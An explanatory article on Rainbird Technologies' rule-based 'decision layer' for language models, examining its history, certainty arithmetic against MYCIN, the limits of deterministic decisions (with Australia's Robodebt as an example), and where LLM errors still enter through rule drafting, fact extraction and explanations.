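# Rainbird AI and its claim to make language-model decisions deterministic and free of hallucination

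## Rainbird and how it came to sell itself as a safeguard for language models

Rainbird Technologies is a British company that sells software for making decisions by rule, such as whether a bank should approve a mortgage or an insurer should investigate a claim. James Duez, an entrepreneur and investor, and Ben Taylor, a computer scientist who had worked at Adobe, started the company in Norwich in 2013. Companies House's *Company Overview for RAINBIRD TECHNOLOGIES LTD (08599568)* dates its incorporation to 5 July 2013. *Rainbird Technologies*, a profile by Techstars, the start-up accelerator that backed the company early on, lists a staff of 11 to 50.

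Rainbird's funding is only partly on record. FinSMEs' *Rainbird Technologies Raises over £1M in Funding* (2015) reported a round in which New Anglia Capital invested £650,000. McQueen, in *Rainbird secures £2.2m to fuel expansion*, an undated company post, announced a £2.2 million investment and a staff of thirty. The asset manager Gresham House Ventures invested in April 2019, according to Bdaily's *Decision-making platform secures investment supporting international expansion* (2019), but the announcement gave no amount. Wellfound's *Rainbird is an established intelligent automation business supporting world-leading brands* puts the total raised at $561,000, which cannot be right if New Anglia Capital alone invested £650,000.

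Since 2023 Rainbird has presented its program as the remedy for the unreliability of language models. The program's design comes from a much older branch of artificial intelligence, and the sales argument is hard to follow without some vocabulary from both that branch and language models.

### Basic terms

In the 1980s programmers built expert systems, which hold a specialist's knowledge as explicit if-then rules and apply them to a case. Researchers call this approach symbolic AI, because the program works on readable conditions and conclusions rather than numerical patterns learned from data. *Why doesn't AI work very well*, an article for lay readers by the computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez, describes such systems as reliable and explainable, but also inflexible and very laborious to program. Rainbird's product belongs to this family, although the company has usually preferred newer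 names for it.

Rainbird keeps its rules in a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relationships between them, which older company material calls a knowledge map. A fact is two things joined by a relationship, with a percentage of certainty. In the sample mortgage case in *From your knowledge to proven decisions*, Rainbird's 2026 page for its current platform, a relationship called "decision" joins application APP-3003 to the outcome "approve" with 100% certainty. A rule is a set of conditions under which the program may infer a new fact. In the mortgage case, approval becomes a candidate only if all seven required assessments are complete, the application breaches no policy rule, nothing needs an underwriter's judgement and no conditions remain outstanding. A separate policy fact ranks the possible outcomes so that the strictest always applies, with decline above referral and referral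 above conditional approval. The example has 351 rules in total.

The reasoning engine is the symbolic program that applies the rules to the facts of a case. It contains no language model. Rainbird calls it deterministic, meaning that the same rules and input facts always give the same output. Each decision comes with an evidence tree, a record of the rules, facts and certainties that led to it.

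A large language model (LLM), by contrast, is trained on text and produces language by predicting what comes next, and a likely continuation may not be true. A hallucination is a fluent statement by such a model that is false or has no support in its sources. Garcez gives the example of citing research papers that do not exist. In lending, a model might invent a clause of the lender's policy, and an applicant could be refused because of it.

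Rainbird calls its combination of the two technologies neurosymbolic AI. Broadly, the term covers any system that combines neural networks, the class of trained models that includes LLMs, with explicit logic or rules. Many researchers want a narrower definition. *Neurosymbolic AI* (Garcez and Lamb, 2020) considers only work that integrates learning and logic "in a principled way". *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) adopts the same stricter reading after noting that people use the term for many different kinds of combination.

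The difference between integrated and hybrid systems matters for Rainbird. In an integrated system, researchers translate the logic into the neural network. They may set the network's initial weights from known rules, or add a penalty for breaking the rules to the error that training tries to reduce. They may also extract rules from a trained network, correct them and put them back. In a hybrid system, the neural and symbolic components stay separate and exchange messages. Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, gives the examples of a knowledge graph that communicates with a neural network and a symbolic proof assistant that checks an LLM's outputs.

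Rainbird's product is a hybrid that combines a knowledge graph with an LLM. *The Decision Layer*, a 2026 Rainbird essay, states that a finished graph does not depend on the LLM that helped to build it. Garcez and Lamb concede that someone with a specific problem may do best to use an existing knowledge base alongside a neural network. But this arrangement does not bring the benefits that researchers hope for from integration, such as networks that need less data or that themselves learn to reason soundly. An LLM connected to Rainbird is as prone to hallucinate as it was before, so any gain in reliability comes from taking the decision away from it.

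### The pitch from 2015 to 2026

In 2015, before any of this, Rainbird was selling a platform to "automate knowledge-work", as FinSMEs reported. Business users drew concepts and relationships in a visual editor or wrote them in RBLang, Rainbird's own modelling language. The post on the £2.2 million investment describes the product as a "cognitive reasoning engine" and predicts that most customers will use it as a chatbot or as a back-office program for underwriting and fraud. The post is undated, but it lists Duez as executive chairman, the position he held in April 2019, and by May 2023 he was chief executive. He contrasted Rainbird's "human down" method, which starts from what experts know, with the "data up" method of machine learning, which was getting most of the press attention at the time.

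By April 2019 Rainbird was being compared with robotic process automation (RPA), software that carries out repetitive clerical tasks. Bdaily called Rainbird a "business automation platform". The company's own release, *Gresham House Ventures invests in automated decision-making platform Rainbird* (Samarnath), said that Rainbird automates decisions, whereas RPA automates tasks. It also distinguished the product from simple decision trees, but did not mention LLMs.

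Rainbird now gives a different history on its website. It calls 2017 "The great fork", the year when a famous research paper gave machines language and the industry followed, while Rainbird stayed on the other path. This is a fair description of the technology, since Rainbird did keep to symbolic reasoning. But it isn't what the company was telling customers at the time, because in 2019 Rainbird was still comparing itself with clerical automation.

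Rainbird turned to LLMs with Co-Author, a tool that used them to draft knowledge graphs from a customer's documents. Its product page is undated but mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. On that page Rainbird warns that nobody can safely delegate decisions to LLMs, but offers to use them to write the models that will make the decisions. These positions are compatible because the LLM only produces a draft, which experts inspect and amend before the symbolic engine uses it to decide. Drafting with LLMs also reduced the labour of writing rules by hand, the old weakness of expert systems, and so made Rainbird's product cheaper to build. Duez's *White paper on the power of symbolic AI in the enterprise* presents Rainbird as a platform "to scale GPT-4 and other LLMs safely".

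The company's press releases changed more slowly. *Dr Lorien Pratt, Inventor of Decision Intelligence, Joins Rainbird Technologies as Advisor* (McQueen, 2023), released on 10 May 2023, still described the company's business as "decision intelligence" and its product as "next-generation symbolic AI". It used the word "neurosymbolic" only towards the end, in a quotation from Pratt and in its own closing line about a "new era of neuro-symbolic AI", and it did not mention LLMs. By 24 January 2024, the standard company description at the foot of *Qintess and Rainbird Technologies forge strategic partnership* (McQueen, 2024) promised the benefits of generative AI without "pitfalls like bias and hallucination".

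Rainbird's next product was Noesis. The company announced early access from January 2025 and promised to "eliminate hallucinations through deterministic reasoning". Noesis was built around a fine-tuned LLM, a general model trained further to turn documents into Rainbird knowledge graphs. Earlier tools had been for business experts who did not program, but Noesis was for software developers, who could use it through a programming interface. Rainbird's *Noesis*, a later product page, adds that the model was available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that it could deliver "production-ready guardrails in minutes, not weeks". Rainbird's *The Ultimate AI Trust Layer*, from the same period, pairs Noesis with the symbolic engine under a new slogan. By 2 September 2025 the company was calling itself "the pioneer in deterministic and auditable AI" (McQueen, 2025, *Rainbird Technologies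 Appoints Coenraad van der Poel as Chief Revenue Officer*).

Noesis lasted less than two years. Rainbird's *Overview* of its experimental projects now lists it as closed, without a date or a reason. Other Rainbird tools do the same job. The company's *Change log* records the November 2025 open beta release of "Generate from documentation", which builds graphs from prompts and business documents. Another pilot project equips Anthropic's model Claude to act as a Rainbird knowledge engineer. Rainbird therefore kept the method after closing the product, though the closure would have affected any customer who had built on the fine-tuned model.

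Late in 2025 Duez also made a broader argument in *AI Has Hit the Limits of Scale*, saying that making models bigger would not cure their weaknesses and that businesses needed a separate layer for reasoning. The headline has dated, because language models kept improving quickly through 2026. The case for a separate layer holds up better, because a bank may want its own policy applied identically to every applicant however capable the model is.

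In 2026 the slogan became the "decision layer", and the intended user changed again. *The Decision Layer*, which Rainbird wrote after "thirteen years" in business, addresses companies that run AI agents, programs in which an LLM plans and carries out a series of steps. When an agent must approve or refuse something, it sends the question to Rainbird, either through a programming interface or through MCP, a standard way for agents to call outside tools, and continues once it has the answer. The platform is called Rae, and its rules are written in a language called Raelog. An additional programme, Foundry, encodes all of a company's policies and checks them for conflicts, overlaps and gaps. The branding is still inconsistent. Rainbird's *Give your AI agents a decision layer they can trust* presents Foundry and a reasoning engine without mentioning Rae, while the company history page still calls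 Rae "the trust layer for the AI era".

The design has changed little, despite the new names. The 2019 release describes a goal-based engine that works from knowledge maps written by experts and produces an evidence tree for audit. The 2026 description includes the same features, with Raelog in place of RBLang. But an LLM now often drafts the rules, with experts checking its work, and the questions increasingly come from an AI agent instead of a person at a chatbot.

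Rainbird has changed how it describes its engine's use of uncertainty, but the feature remains. In *Rainbird v Other Rules Engines*, an older, undated post, McQueen explained that the product "works by juggling probabilities". It used uncertainty to plan its queries and returned a range of answers, each with its own certainty. On its 2026 platform page, Rainbird writes that the engine "never approximates", but also that it attaches a certainty to every rule and fact and combines these by formula. The arithmetic can be exact and repeatable even when the figures are rough estimates. If an expert enters 80% where 60% would be nearer the truth, the engine will calculate correctly from the wrong number. "Never approximates" is therefore a fair description of the calculation but a misleading one of the decision as a whole. *Using GPT-4 to create "glass box" explainable models*, a post promoting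 Co-Author on OpenAI's forum, still offered "probabilistic rules" as a selling point, but by 2026 Rainbird was using "probabilistic" to describe what is wrong with language models.

### Guardrail and decision layer

Rainbird's marketing mixes two jobs that its engine might do for an LLM, acting as a guardrail and acting as a decision layer. A guardrail checks or limits the LLM's output. If a customer asks whether a policy covers flood damage, the LLM writes an answer, and the guardrail compares it with the rules and either releases or blocks it. A decision layer makes the decision in place of the LLM. In the same example, the LLM might collect the details of the claim, but the engine works out whether the policy covers it, and the LLM at most puts the result into words.

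A guardrail lets through any false statement that no rule covers. A decision layer gives only answers that its rules support, but those answers depend on the facts it receives. If an LLM misreads a customer's free text when turning it into structured facts, the engine will apply its rules correctly to the wrong facts.

*The Ultimate AI Trust Layer* offers Rainbird's engine for "guardrailing LLM-generated responses or serving as the primary decision-maker". Elsewhere the company has argued that guardrails are not enough. In *Beyond Guardrails*, Duez responded to Amazon, which had extended the automated reasoning checks in Bedrock Guardrails, a service that tests LLM outputs against rules drawn from a policy document. Duez called Amazon's approach "allow-all", because an answer passes unless a rule catches it, and Rainbird's "deny all", because the engine outputs only what it has derived.

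That distinction is sound, and it is the best part of Duez's argument. He also argued, less convincingly, that a checker can test each rule only in isolation and so works poorly where rules interact, as when an income threshold depends on employment status, which in turn depends on residency. But a program can test all those conditions together whether it is checking an answer or producing one. By his own description, Amazon's policies consist of variables and logical rules, which is what such a test needs.

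The web page that carries his post ends with "When high-stakes applications need AI guardrails, come to us." This is probably just a standard footer, but the same ambiguity appears in Rainbird's products. The company's 2026 homepage, which is all about the decision layer, also advertises Klick Guardrail, a tool built on Rainbird for reviewing pharmaceutical marketing material. A buyer would need to ask which of the two jobs the engine does in a given product, because a promise of "no hallucination" covers much less when an LLM still writes the answer.

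Other firms were making much the same offer. In June 2026 the software company Decisions relaunched its rules engine as a "control layer" for enterprise AI. In a conference talk, *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, Porcelli (2026) recommended pairing LLM agents with decision models written in DMN, a published, vendor-neutral standard for business rules. Rainbird responds to such competitors with a chart on its website comparing Rae with generative AI, agentic AI and ordinary rules engines on five requirements, including giving the same answer to the same facts and reasoning with incomplete information. Rainbird chose the requirements and did the scoring itself, and it rates only Rae as meeting all five.

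## What a deterministic decision is, and what it guarantees

Rainbird promises that the same facts always give the same answer. The easiest way to judge this promise is to follow one decision through the engine. *Decisions*, a Rainbird reference page for programmers, uses the question "Can Ben claim?" as a small insurance example.

### From question to answer

A program first opens a session on one version of a knowledge graph. It can then supply any facts it already has, such as that Ben holds a Gold policy, each with a certainty from 1% to 100%. Next it sends the query, which names Ben and the relationship "can claim" and leaves the other end of the relationship blank for the engine to fill. In the printed example, the engine returns the question "What type of loss has Ben suffered?" with cosmetic damage, water damage, loss and theft as possible answers. In a separate example on the same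 page, the user types "Can Ben claim?" in plain English and supplies no facts, and the engine returns a question about which policy Ben holds.

Rainbird prints neither the rules behind these questions nor a final decision. Two invented rules will show how the engine could reach one:

- Rule 1: a person can claim for a loss if the person holds a policy, the person suffered that loss, and the policy covers it.
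- Rule 2: a policy covers a loss if the policy is Gold and the loss is not cosmetic damage.

The engine starts from the goal, a fact of the form "Ben can claim for something", and looks for a rule that could produce it. Rule 1 could, so the engine next tries to establish that rule's three conditions. For each one, it follows the order in Rainbird's *Match, Infer, Ask process*. It looks first for a fact it already has or can fetch from a connected data source, then for a rule that would supply the fact, and only then asks the user. If the program has already supplied Ben's Gold policy, the first condition matches at once. Ben's loss is not in the available data and no rule can infer it, so the engine asks the user, who answers "water damage". The third condition has no stored fact either, but Rule 2 can supply one because the policy is Gold and water damage is not cosmetic. All three conditions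 now hold, so the engine returns the answer that Ben can claim for water damage.

Programmers call this method backward chaining. The alternative, forward chaining, starts from the available facts and applies every rule they satisfy, whether or not the result is relevant to the question. Working backwards saves effort in a large graph. In the earlier sample mortgage case, which has 351 rules, Rainbird reports that the engine followed 37 relationships, fetched data four times, asked one question and finished in 380 milliseconds. With backward chaining, nobody has to draw a flow chart for every kind of case either, because the engine works out a route through the rules each time.

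### How the engine arrives at a percentage

If every rule and fact in Ben's case is 100% certain, so is the answer. Many decisions are less clear-cut, and Rainbird lets people build that uncertainty into a rule. According to Rainbird's *Rules*, each rule has a maximum certainty, which its conclusion reaches only if all the conditions hold with full certainty. Each condition has a weight relative to the others. The rule fails if a mandatory condition is not met, while an optional condition only adds certainty. If the conclusion's certainty is below a minimum, 20% by default, the engine does not create the fact.

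Rainbird's *The Salience Chart*, which explains a diagram of how much each condition contributed, adds two details. The contributions add up to the final certainty, and an optional condition that the user skips counts as a fact with 0% certainty. Together these descriptions imply the following formula, which is a reconstruction and does not appear in the documentation:

certainty = rule maximum × (sum of weight × fact certainty) ÷ (sum of weights)

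Suppose an insurer writes a rule for concluding that a claim is genuine, with a maximum of 80%. The invented conditions below have weights of 100, 50 and 50, and nobody has supplied the optional plumber's report.

| Condition | Weight | Certainty of the fact | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy covers the loss | 100 | 100% | 40% |
| The photographs match the described damage | 50 | 90% | 18% |
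| A plumber's report confirms the cause (optional) | 50 | 0% (skipped) | 0% |
| **Result** | | | **58%** |

The first condition has half of the total weight, so it contributes its maximum of 40%, which is half of 80%. The second could contribute 20%, but it contributes 18% because the assessor is only 90% sure.

The answer depends heavily on the weights. If the author gives the plumber's report a weight of 40 instead of 50, the same evidence yields 61%. An insurer that had set the rule's minimum at 60% would then accept a claim it otherwise would not have, only because an expert thought a missing report mattered less.

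The weighted average also lets strong evidence make up for weak evidence, even on a condition the author considers essential. For example, a rule might have three mandatory conditions of equal weight, two certain and the third supported by a fact with 10% certainty. If the rule's maximum is 100%, the formula gives the conclusion 70% certainty. An author who wants the weakest condition to limit the conclusion would have to add that limit separately.

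Rainbird advertises a "documented algebra" for combining certainties in its newer Raelog engine, but the pages on rules and the salience chart describe the RBLang product. Those pages show what goes into the calculation for a single rule, but they do not explain what happens when several rules support the same fact. Suppose two rules each conclude with 58% certainty that a claim is genuine. If the engine keeps the higher figure, the result is 58%. If it treats the rules as independent evidence and adds them up as one famous older system did, the result is 82%. Both methods are deterministic, and a customer would need to know which one the engine uses before setting a threshold for paying claims.

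### The precedent of MYCIN

That older system was MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to diagnose and recommend treatment for meningitis and blood infections. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan gave its rules "certainty factors", numbers from −1 to 1 for how far a piece of evidence should raise or lower belief in a conclusion. Rainbird's *Rules and expressions* also calls the figure attached to a rule a "certainty factor". Like Rainbird, MYCIN reasoned backwards from its goals. MYCIN also had a threshold of 0.2, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the MYCIN team's later account of the method, explains that this was meant to stop the program from pursuing weak leads and asking doctors pointless questions.

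Rainbird's arithmetic differs from MYCIN's, though. When a MYCIN rule had several conditions, the program multiplied the lowest certainty among them by the rule's own factor. Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, gives the example of a heart attack rule with a factor of 0.9 and two conditions with certainties of 0.7 and 0.9. MYCIN's method gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Rainbird's apparent method, with equal weights, would give 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When two MYCIN rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, the program combined them as x + y − xy, so 0.5 and 0.9 gave 0.95.

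One classic objection to MYCIN's certainty factors is that readers easily mistake them for probabilities, when they measure changes in belief. Adams (1976) showed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose new evidence raises the probability of one diagnosis from 80% to 90%, and of another from 20% to 80%. The first is still more probable, but its certainty factor is 0.5 and the second's is 0.75, because the second has moved further towards certainty. Rainbird's documentation describes the percentage on a fact as how certain it is, so its users could make the same mistake. If one expert enters the probability that a claim is fraudulent and another enters the strength of a clue, the engine will combine the two figures as if they meant the same thing.

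Heckerman objected, more fundamentally, that new evidence can weaken the conclusion of an uncertain rule, unlike that of a logical one. Parallel lines do not meet, whatever else is known about them. But suppose a burglar alarm seems to have sounded, and a rule treats the alarm as strong evidence of burglary. The radio then reports an earthquake, which could also have set it off. The report makes it more likely that the alarm sounded but less likely that there was a burglary, yet the rule still passes the extra belief in the alarm on to the burglary. The method also mishandles correlated evidence, counting radio, television and newspaper reports of the same disaster as three confirmations even if all three came from one source. In *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), Heckerman worked out which independence assumptions the method requires and concluded that they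 rarely hold in practice.

Rainbird has presented the independence of its rules as a strength. McQueen wrote that rule authors can describe their expertise in small, uncertain pieces and change each rule without working through the consequences elsewhere. That is safe for strict rules, but Heckerman showed that this independence is unreliable for uncertain ones. A single Rainbird rule can't push its conclusion above its maximum, so duplicate evidence would not accumulate within it as it did in MYCIN. But two conditions that rest on the same payslip would still give that payslip double weight.

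MYCIN's defenders could point to its results. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper replaced the program's certainty factors with coarser ones and reran ten meningitis cases. Rounding every factor to the nearest 0.2 changed the suspected organisms in three cases and the recommended treatment in none. Even when they allowed only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, the treatment changed in just three cases. Adams accepted that MYCIN worked well, and attributed this to its short chains of reasoning and simple hypotheses.

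The result may not carry over to lending or insurance. One antibiotic often works against several organisms, so MYCIN could change its diagnosis without changing the prescription. Under a payout rule with a cut-off at 60%, a small change in a score near 60% can reverse the decision. A Rainbird customer could easily test whether the exact figures matter by running the same experiment on past cases, varying the weights a little and counting how many decisions change.

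Rainbird also promises "calibrated certainty" on its website. In statistics, a system is calibrated if about 80% of the conclusions it rates 80% certain turn out to be true, and likewise for other percentages. To check this, an insurer would have to collect the claims that the engine had rated 80% likely to be genuine and find out how many were. Rainbird publishes no such comparison alongside that promise. The phrase may mean only that experts adjusted the weights until the results looked right to them. That is a reasonable way to build a model, but it shows only that the results match the judgment of the experts, who may be overconfident.

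None of this matters much for decisions that follow from strict rules. Whether Ben's policy covers water damage is a question about the wording of a contract, and every step of Rainbird's mortgage example is 100% certain. Problems arise when a company uses the percentages to estimate something about the world, such as whether a customer is lying.

### Repeatable and correct

Rainbird's engine is very likely deterministic, because programs that apply fixed rules and make no random choices normally are. But the guarantee holds only while the rules and the facts stay the same, and in live use both can change. A new session uses the live version of the graph unless the caller names another, so an applicant who returns after an update may be assessed under different rules. Rainbird's *Facts* lists the places a fact can come from, including outside data sources and users' answers. If a credit agency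 updates its file overnight, or a second clerk enters 70% certainty where the first entered 90%, the engine may reach a different decision about the same person. To repeat a decision exactly, a company would have to keep the version of the rules and every fact the engine used.

A repeatable decision can still be wrong every time. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known example from government. From 2015, the government compared the income welfare recipients had reported with annual tax office figures to find people it had overpaid. When the records disagreed and the person did not supply payslips, the scheme divided the annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result, even though benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

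For example, a person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the second half. Averaging the income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the thirteen in which the person earned nothing. Every time the calculation runs, it wrongly treats the correctly paid benefits as an overpayment.

The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawfully claimed debts at about A$1.76 billion, from some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Rainbird had nothing to do with the scheme, which failed as much because of officials as because of software. But a deterministic engine given the averaging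 rule would have produced the same debts and recorded the reasoning behind each one.

A deterministic decision can still be unfair. In its guide *How does Rainbird work?*, Rainbird tells customers that its models "don't suffer from noise and bias like humans do". Once the facts are settled, a deterministic engine does remove noise, which is unwanted variation, as when two underwriters reach different conclusions on the same file. It does not remove bias, which is error that consistently leans in one direction. A lender's rule that requires five years of British addresses will count against recent immigrants every time, however sound their finances.

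Still, consistency is worth having even when the rules are imperfect. Two people in the same position get the same answer, whichever clerk opens the file. Applicants can find out whether they qualify before they apply. Mistakes are also easier to trace because they follow a pattern, unlike the occasional, differing mistakes of a hundred underwriters. If a lender discovers that one rule treats pension income incorrectly, it can correct the rule, find every decision that used it and run those cases again.

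Robodebt shows the limit of this argument too, because a consistent error is easier to repair only if somebody with the power to change the rule wants to. The averaging error was highly consistent, and people did find it. Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that it did not fit the legislation, and from 2017 tribunal members rejected averaged debts in individual cases, but the scheme continued until 2019.

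### Can a language model be repeatable too?

Rainbird contrasts its engine with generative AI, which it says "gives different answers to the same question". That is true of LLMs as most people use them, and much of the variation is deliberate. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can turn this off by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. The software then always picks the most probable token.

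Answers often vary even then. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and the American company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

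The company asked one open-weight model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were the same. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in one test of a smaller model.

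An organisation that runs its own model can therefore have exact repeatability if it accepts slower answers. One that rents a model over the internet depends on the provider, which may also replace the model with a newer version. This repeatability also covers only identical text. If one applicant writes "self-employed plumber" and another writes "I run a plumbing business", a perfectly repeatable LLM could still treat them differently. Rainbird's engine avoids this problem if both descriptions reach it as the same fact. That depends on the person or software that turns the text into facts, and Rainbird warns that responses from its plain-English interface, which uses an LLM, "may vary due to natural language interpretation".

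Some engineers doubt that variation in the model matters much. Steven Sklar, a software engineer who once considered it a severe limitation, argued in *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (2026) that only the result has to be exact, not the way of reaching it. He proposes that AI agents write ordinary, tested programs and call them whenever a task needs the same result every time. He bases this opinion on experience, not measurements, but it supports the basic idea of a decision layer. It also weakens Rainbird's claim to be special, because agents could call any conventional program.

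Repeatability alone does not distinguish Rainbird. A competing rules engine or a spreadsheet can also meet the "Same facts, same answer" requirement in Rainbird's comparison chart. A bank choosing between them would learn more by giving each product the same incomplete applications and comparing the answers with those of its best underwriters.

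## The claim of no hallucination, and where language models still enter

On its website, Rainbird promises decisions with "no hallucination anywhere in the decision path". An earlier Rainbird product page went further and spoke of "completely eliminating the hallucination problem". The argument behind both promises has three premises:

- Language models hallucinate.
- A symbolic reasoning engine cannot hallucinate.
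- In Rainbird's product, the engine makes the decision.

If all three are true, no hallucination can occur at the moment of decision. But somebody has to write the rules, turn an applicant's documents into facts and tell the applicant the outcome. Rainbird offers an LLM for each of these tasks, so whether the promise holds depends on how much of the process counts as "the decision path".

Rainbird's engine cannot hallucinate, because it contains no LLM and can only return what follows from its rules and the facts of the case. A bad rule, such as the income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme, can still produce wrong answers, but that is a different fault from hallucination.

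### Do current models still hallucinate?

Some specialists think hallucination is inherent in language models. Cook (2025), in *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic*, argues that the process that makes models hallucinate also makes them useful, because it lets them connect distant ideas. Cook is a vice president at Amazon Web Services, which sells a remedy for hallucination, and his article contains no measurements.

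Other researchers have measured how often recent models misapply rules. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested exceptions nested inside exceptions, such as a rule that an applicant must pass a test unless she is a veteran, but that a veteran whose exemption has expired must pass it too. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 questions correctly about an invented law on certifying spacecraft. When the researchers repeated the seven failed questions ten times each, the model got all 70 wrong. A prompt telling it to consider each exemption separately cut the wrongful refusals from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals.

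By April most of these errors had disappeared and only about one answer in 68 was wrong, although the model's name had not changed. That weakens the case that LLMs cannot handle such rules. The researchers, whose company Aethis has a product much like Rainbird's, conclude instead that a regulated business cannot rely on an accuracy figure that may change without notice.

Tax calculations have proved harder. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) gave models simplified sections of the US tax code and asked how much a person owed. The best model working alone, GPT-5.1, found the exact amount in 82% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.2 did so in 73%.

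*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 real applications at the Austrian bank Erste. The model found 11 of the 13 policy exceptions the bank already knew about. It also found some that human reviewers had overlooked, including missing collateral, but raised an uncounted number of false alarms.

Most of these errors come from misapplying a rule, not from inventing a source. Either kind gives the customer a false answer in fluent prose. Models released since these tests probably do better, but Rainbird's premise requires only that models still sometimes make such mistakes, and the evidence from 2026 supports that.

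### Drafting the rules

Co-Author, Rainbird's drafting tool, turns up to six documents into a first version of a knowledge graph. Rainbird's *Building with Co-author* says the tool removes images before it starts, and recommends keeping the documents and instructions under about 50,000 words in total. The tool works best with clear policy manuals and less well with documents that rely on unstated assumptions, undefined jargon or complex tables. The same documents can produce a different draft each time.

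Rainbird also lists Co-Author's common errors. A rule may refer to something that does not exist in the graph, use a variable in the wrong place or contain an expression that the engine does not support. Users can ask Co-Author to correct some of these but have to fix others by hand. Such errors pose little danger, because Rainbird does not let anyone create a version of a graph that contains errors.

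A valid rule with the wrong content is more dangerous, because it triggers no error message. Suppose a lender accepts people who are 18 or over, but an LLM drafts a rule that accepts only people over 18. If 200 of 10,000 otherwise eligible applicants are 18, the engine wrongly refuses all 200. It decides the other 9,800 cases correctly, so a reviewer who checks 50 applications at random has a 36% chance of finding no errors. The engine has not hallucinated, but it refuses these applicants because the LLM misstated the policy.

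An LLM may also leave a rule out. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) compared automatically extracted rules with those human annotators found in four documents. Their system covered 55% of the relevant passages in the EU's AI Act and 76% in the US health privacy rule. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, coverage reached 93%.

One missing provision can have a large effect. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, asked LLMs to write programs that decide whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium enterprise. When the law changed in 2015, a transitional clause let many companies keep their old status until March 2018. For companies covered by that clause, programs written by Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the companies' own reports for 2015 in 93.5% of cases when the model was given the clause and in 34.8% when it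 was not. Rainbird's users face the same risk if they upload the main policy but forget an annex.

Erste's experience is more encouraging. Voboril had the model extract rules from the bank's 90-paragraph lending policy five times. Of the 37 distinct rules it found, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. This shows that the model reliably picks out the same paragraphs, though it could misread a paragraph the same way each time. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), which proposes its own method for turning regulations into code, still describes translation into symbolic rules as error-prone despite better models.

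Rainbird wants to automate more of this work. Its *Agentic Knowledge Engineering (Claude Skill)* describes a pilot in which Claude researches a subject, searching the web if necessary, then designs and builds the graph. Claude also writes test cases, runs them on the real engine and changes the graph until they pass. A complex build takes one or two hours. The stated goal is to produce and deploy graphs "without Rainbird training or manual graph changes".

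As a useful safeguard in the pilot, Claude numbers the policy's requirements before it starts and includes those numbers in the rules' names, so an expert can look up the requirement behind each rule. But web research carries a risk, because Claude could fill a gap in a lender's policy with another lender's practice.

### Reading the case

Even perfect rules can give wrong answers if the facts are wrong. Rainbird's */interact* describes an interface that accepts ordinary text, such as a customer's email. An LLM identifies the question and extracts the facts, and the engine applies its rules to those facts.

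The graph limits what the LLM can get wrong. If a policy must be Gold or Silver, the interface will not accept "Platinum". But if a customer writes that she moved from Gold to Silver in May and the LLM extracts "Gold", the interface will accept it and the engine will apply the wrong policy terms. Rainbird acknowledges that "inaccurate facts are still possible within the constraints of the knowledge graph". The LLM's output also varies from one run to the next, and it may miss facts in a very long document.

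Small error rates add up when a decision needs several facts. If an LLM extracts each of seven facts correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all seven right in 0.98⁷ of cases, or about 87%. To get all seven right in 99% of cases, it would need to be about 99.86% accurate on each. Real errors probably cluster in badly written applications, so more applications would be free of errors than this calculation suggests, and not every wrong fact changes the decision. Still, a lender that measures accuracy fact by fact will overestimate how reliable its decisions are.

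The interface returns the extracted facts with each response, so a customer could check them before acting on the result. This is a good safeguard if somebody uses it, but one of the designs Rainbird suggests is "fully autonomous", with no person or AI agent involved after the program sends the data. The interface also does not allow changes to facts, so a mistake discovered during a session means starting again.

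Structured input avoids the problem only if it is structured at its source. If the applicant chooses "Silver" from a menu, or the program fetches the policy type from the insurer's database, no LLM has to interpret a sentence. But if an AI agent reads the customer's email and sends Rainbird a formatted fact, an LLM has still interpreted the email. This may become the usual arrangement, since Rainbird now sells mainly to companies that run AI agents.

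### Wording the explanation

After the engine decides, another tool, /explain, can put the reasons into ordinary language. Rainbird's *Beta APIs* suggests showing these explanations to customers or adding them to reports. According to Rainbird's *NL test agent*, an LLM summarises the whole evidence tree, and the people who write the rules can help by attaching a plain explanation to each one.

A bad summary cannot change the decision, but it can mislead the person who receives it. If the engine refuses a loan because of low income and the summary gives a missed payment as the reason, the applicant may waste months trying to improve a credit record that is already good. The evidence tree would still contain the real reason, so the lender could find the mistake by comparing the summary with the tree. To avoid this risk, a lender can show the prewritten text for each rule instead.

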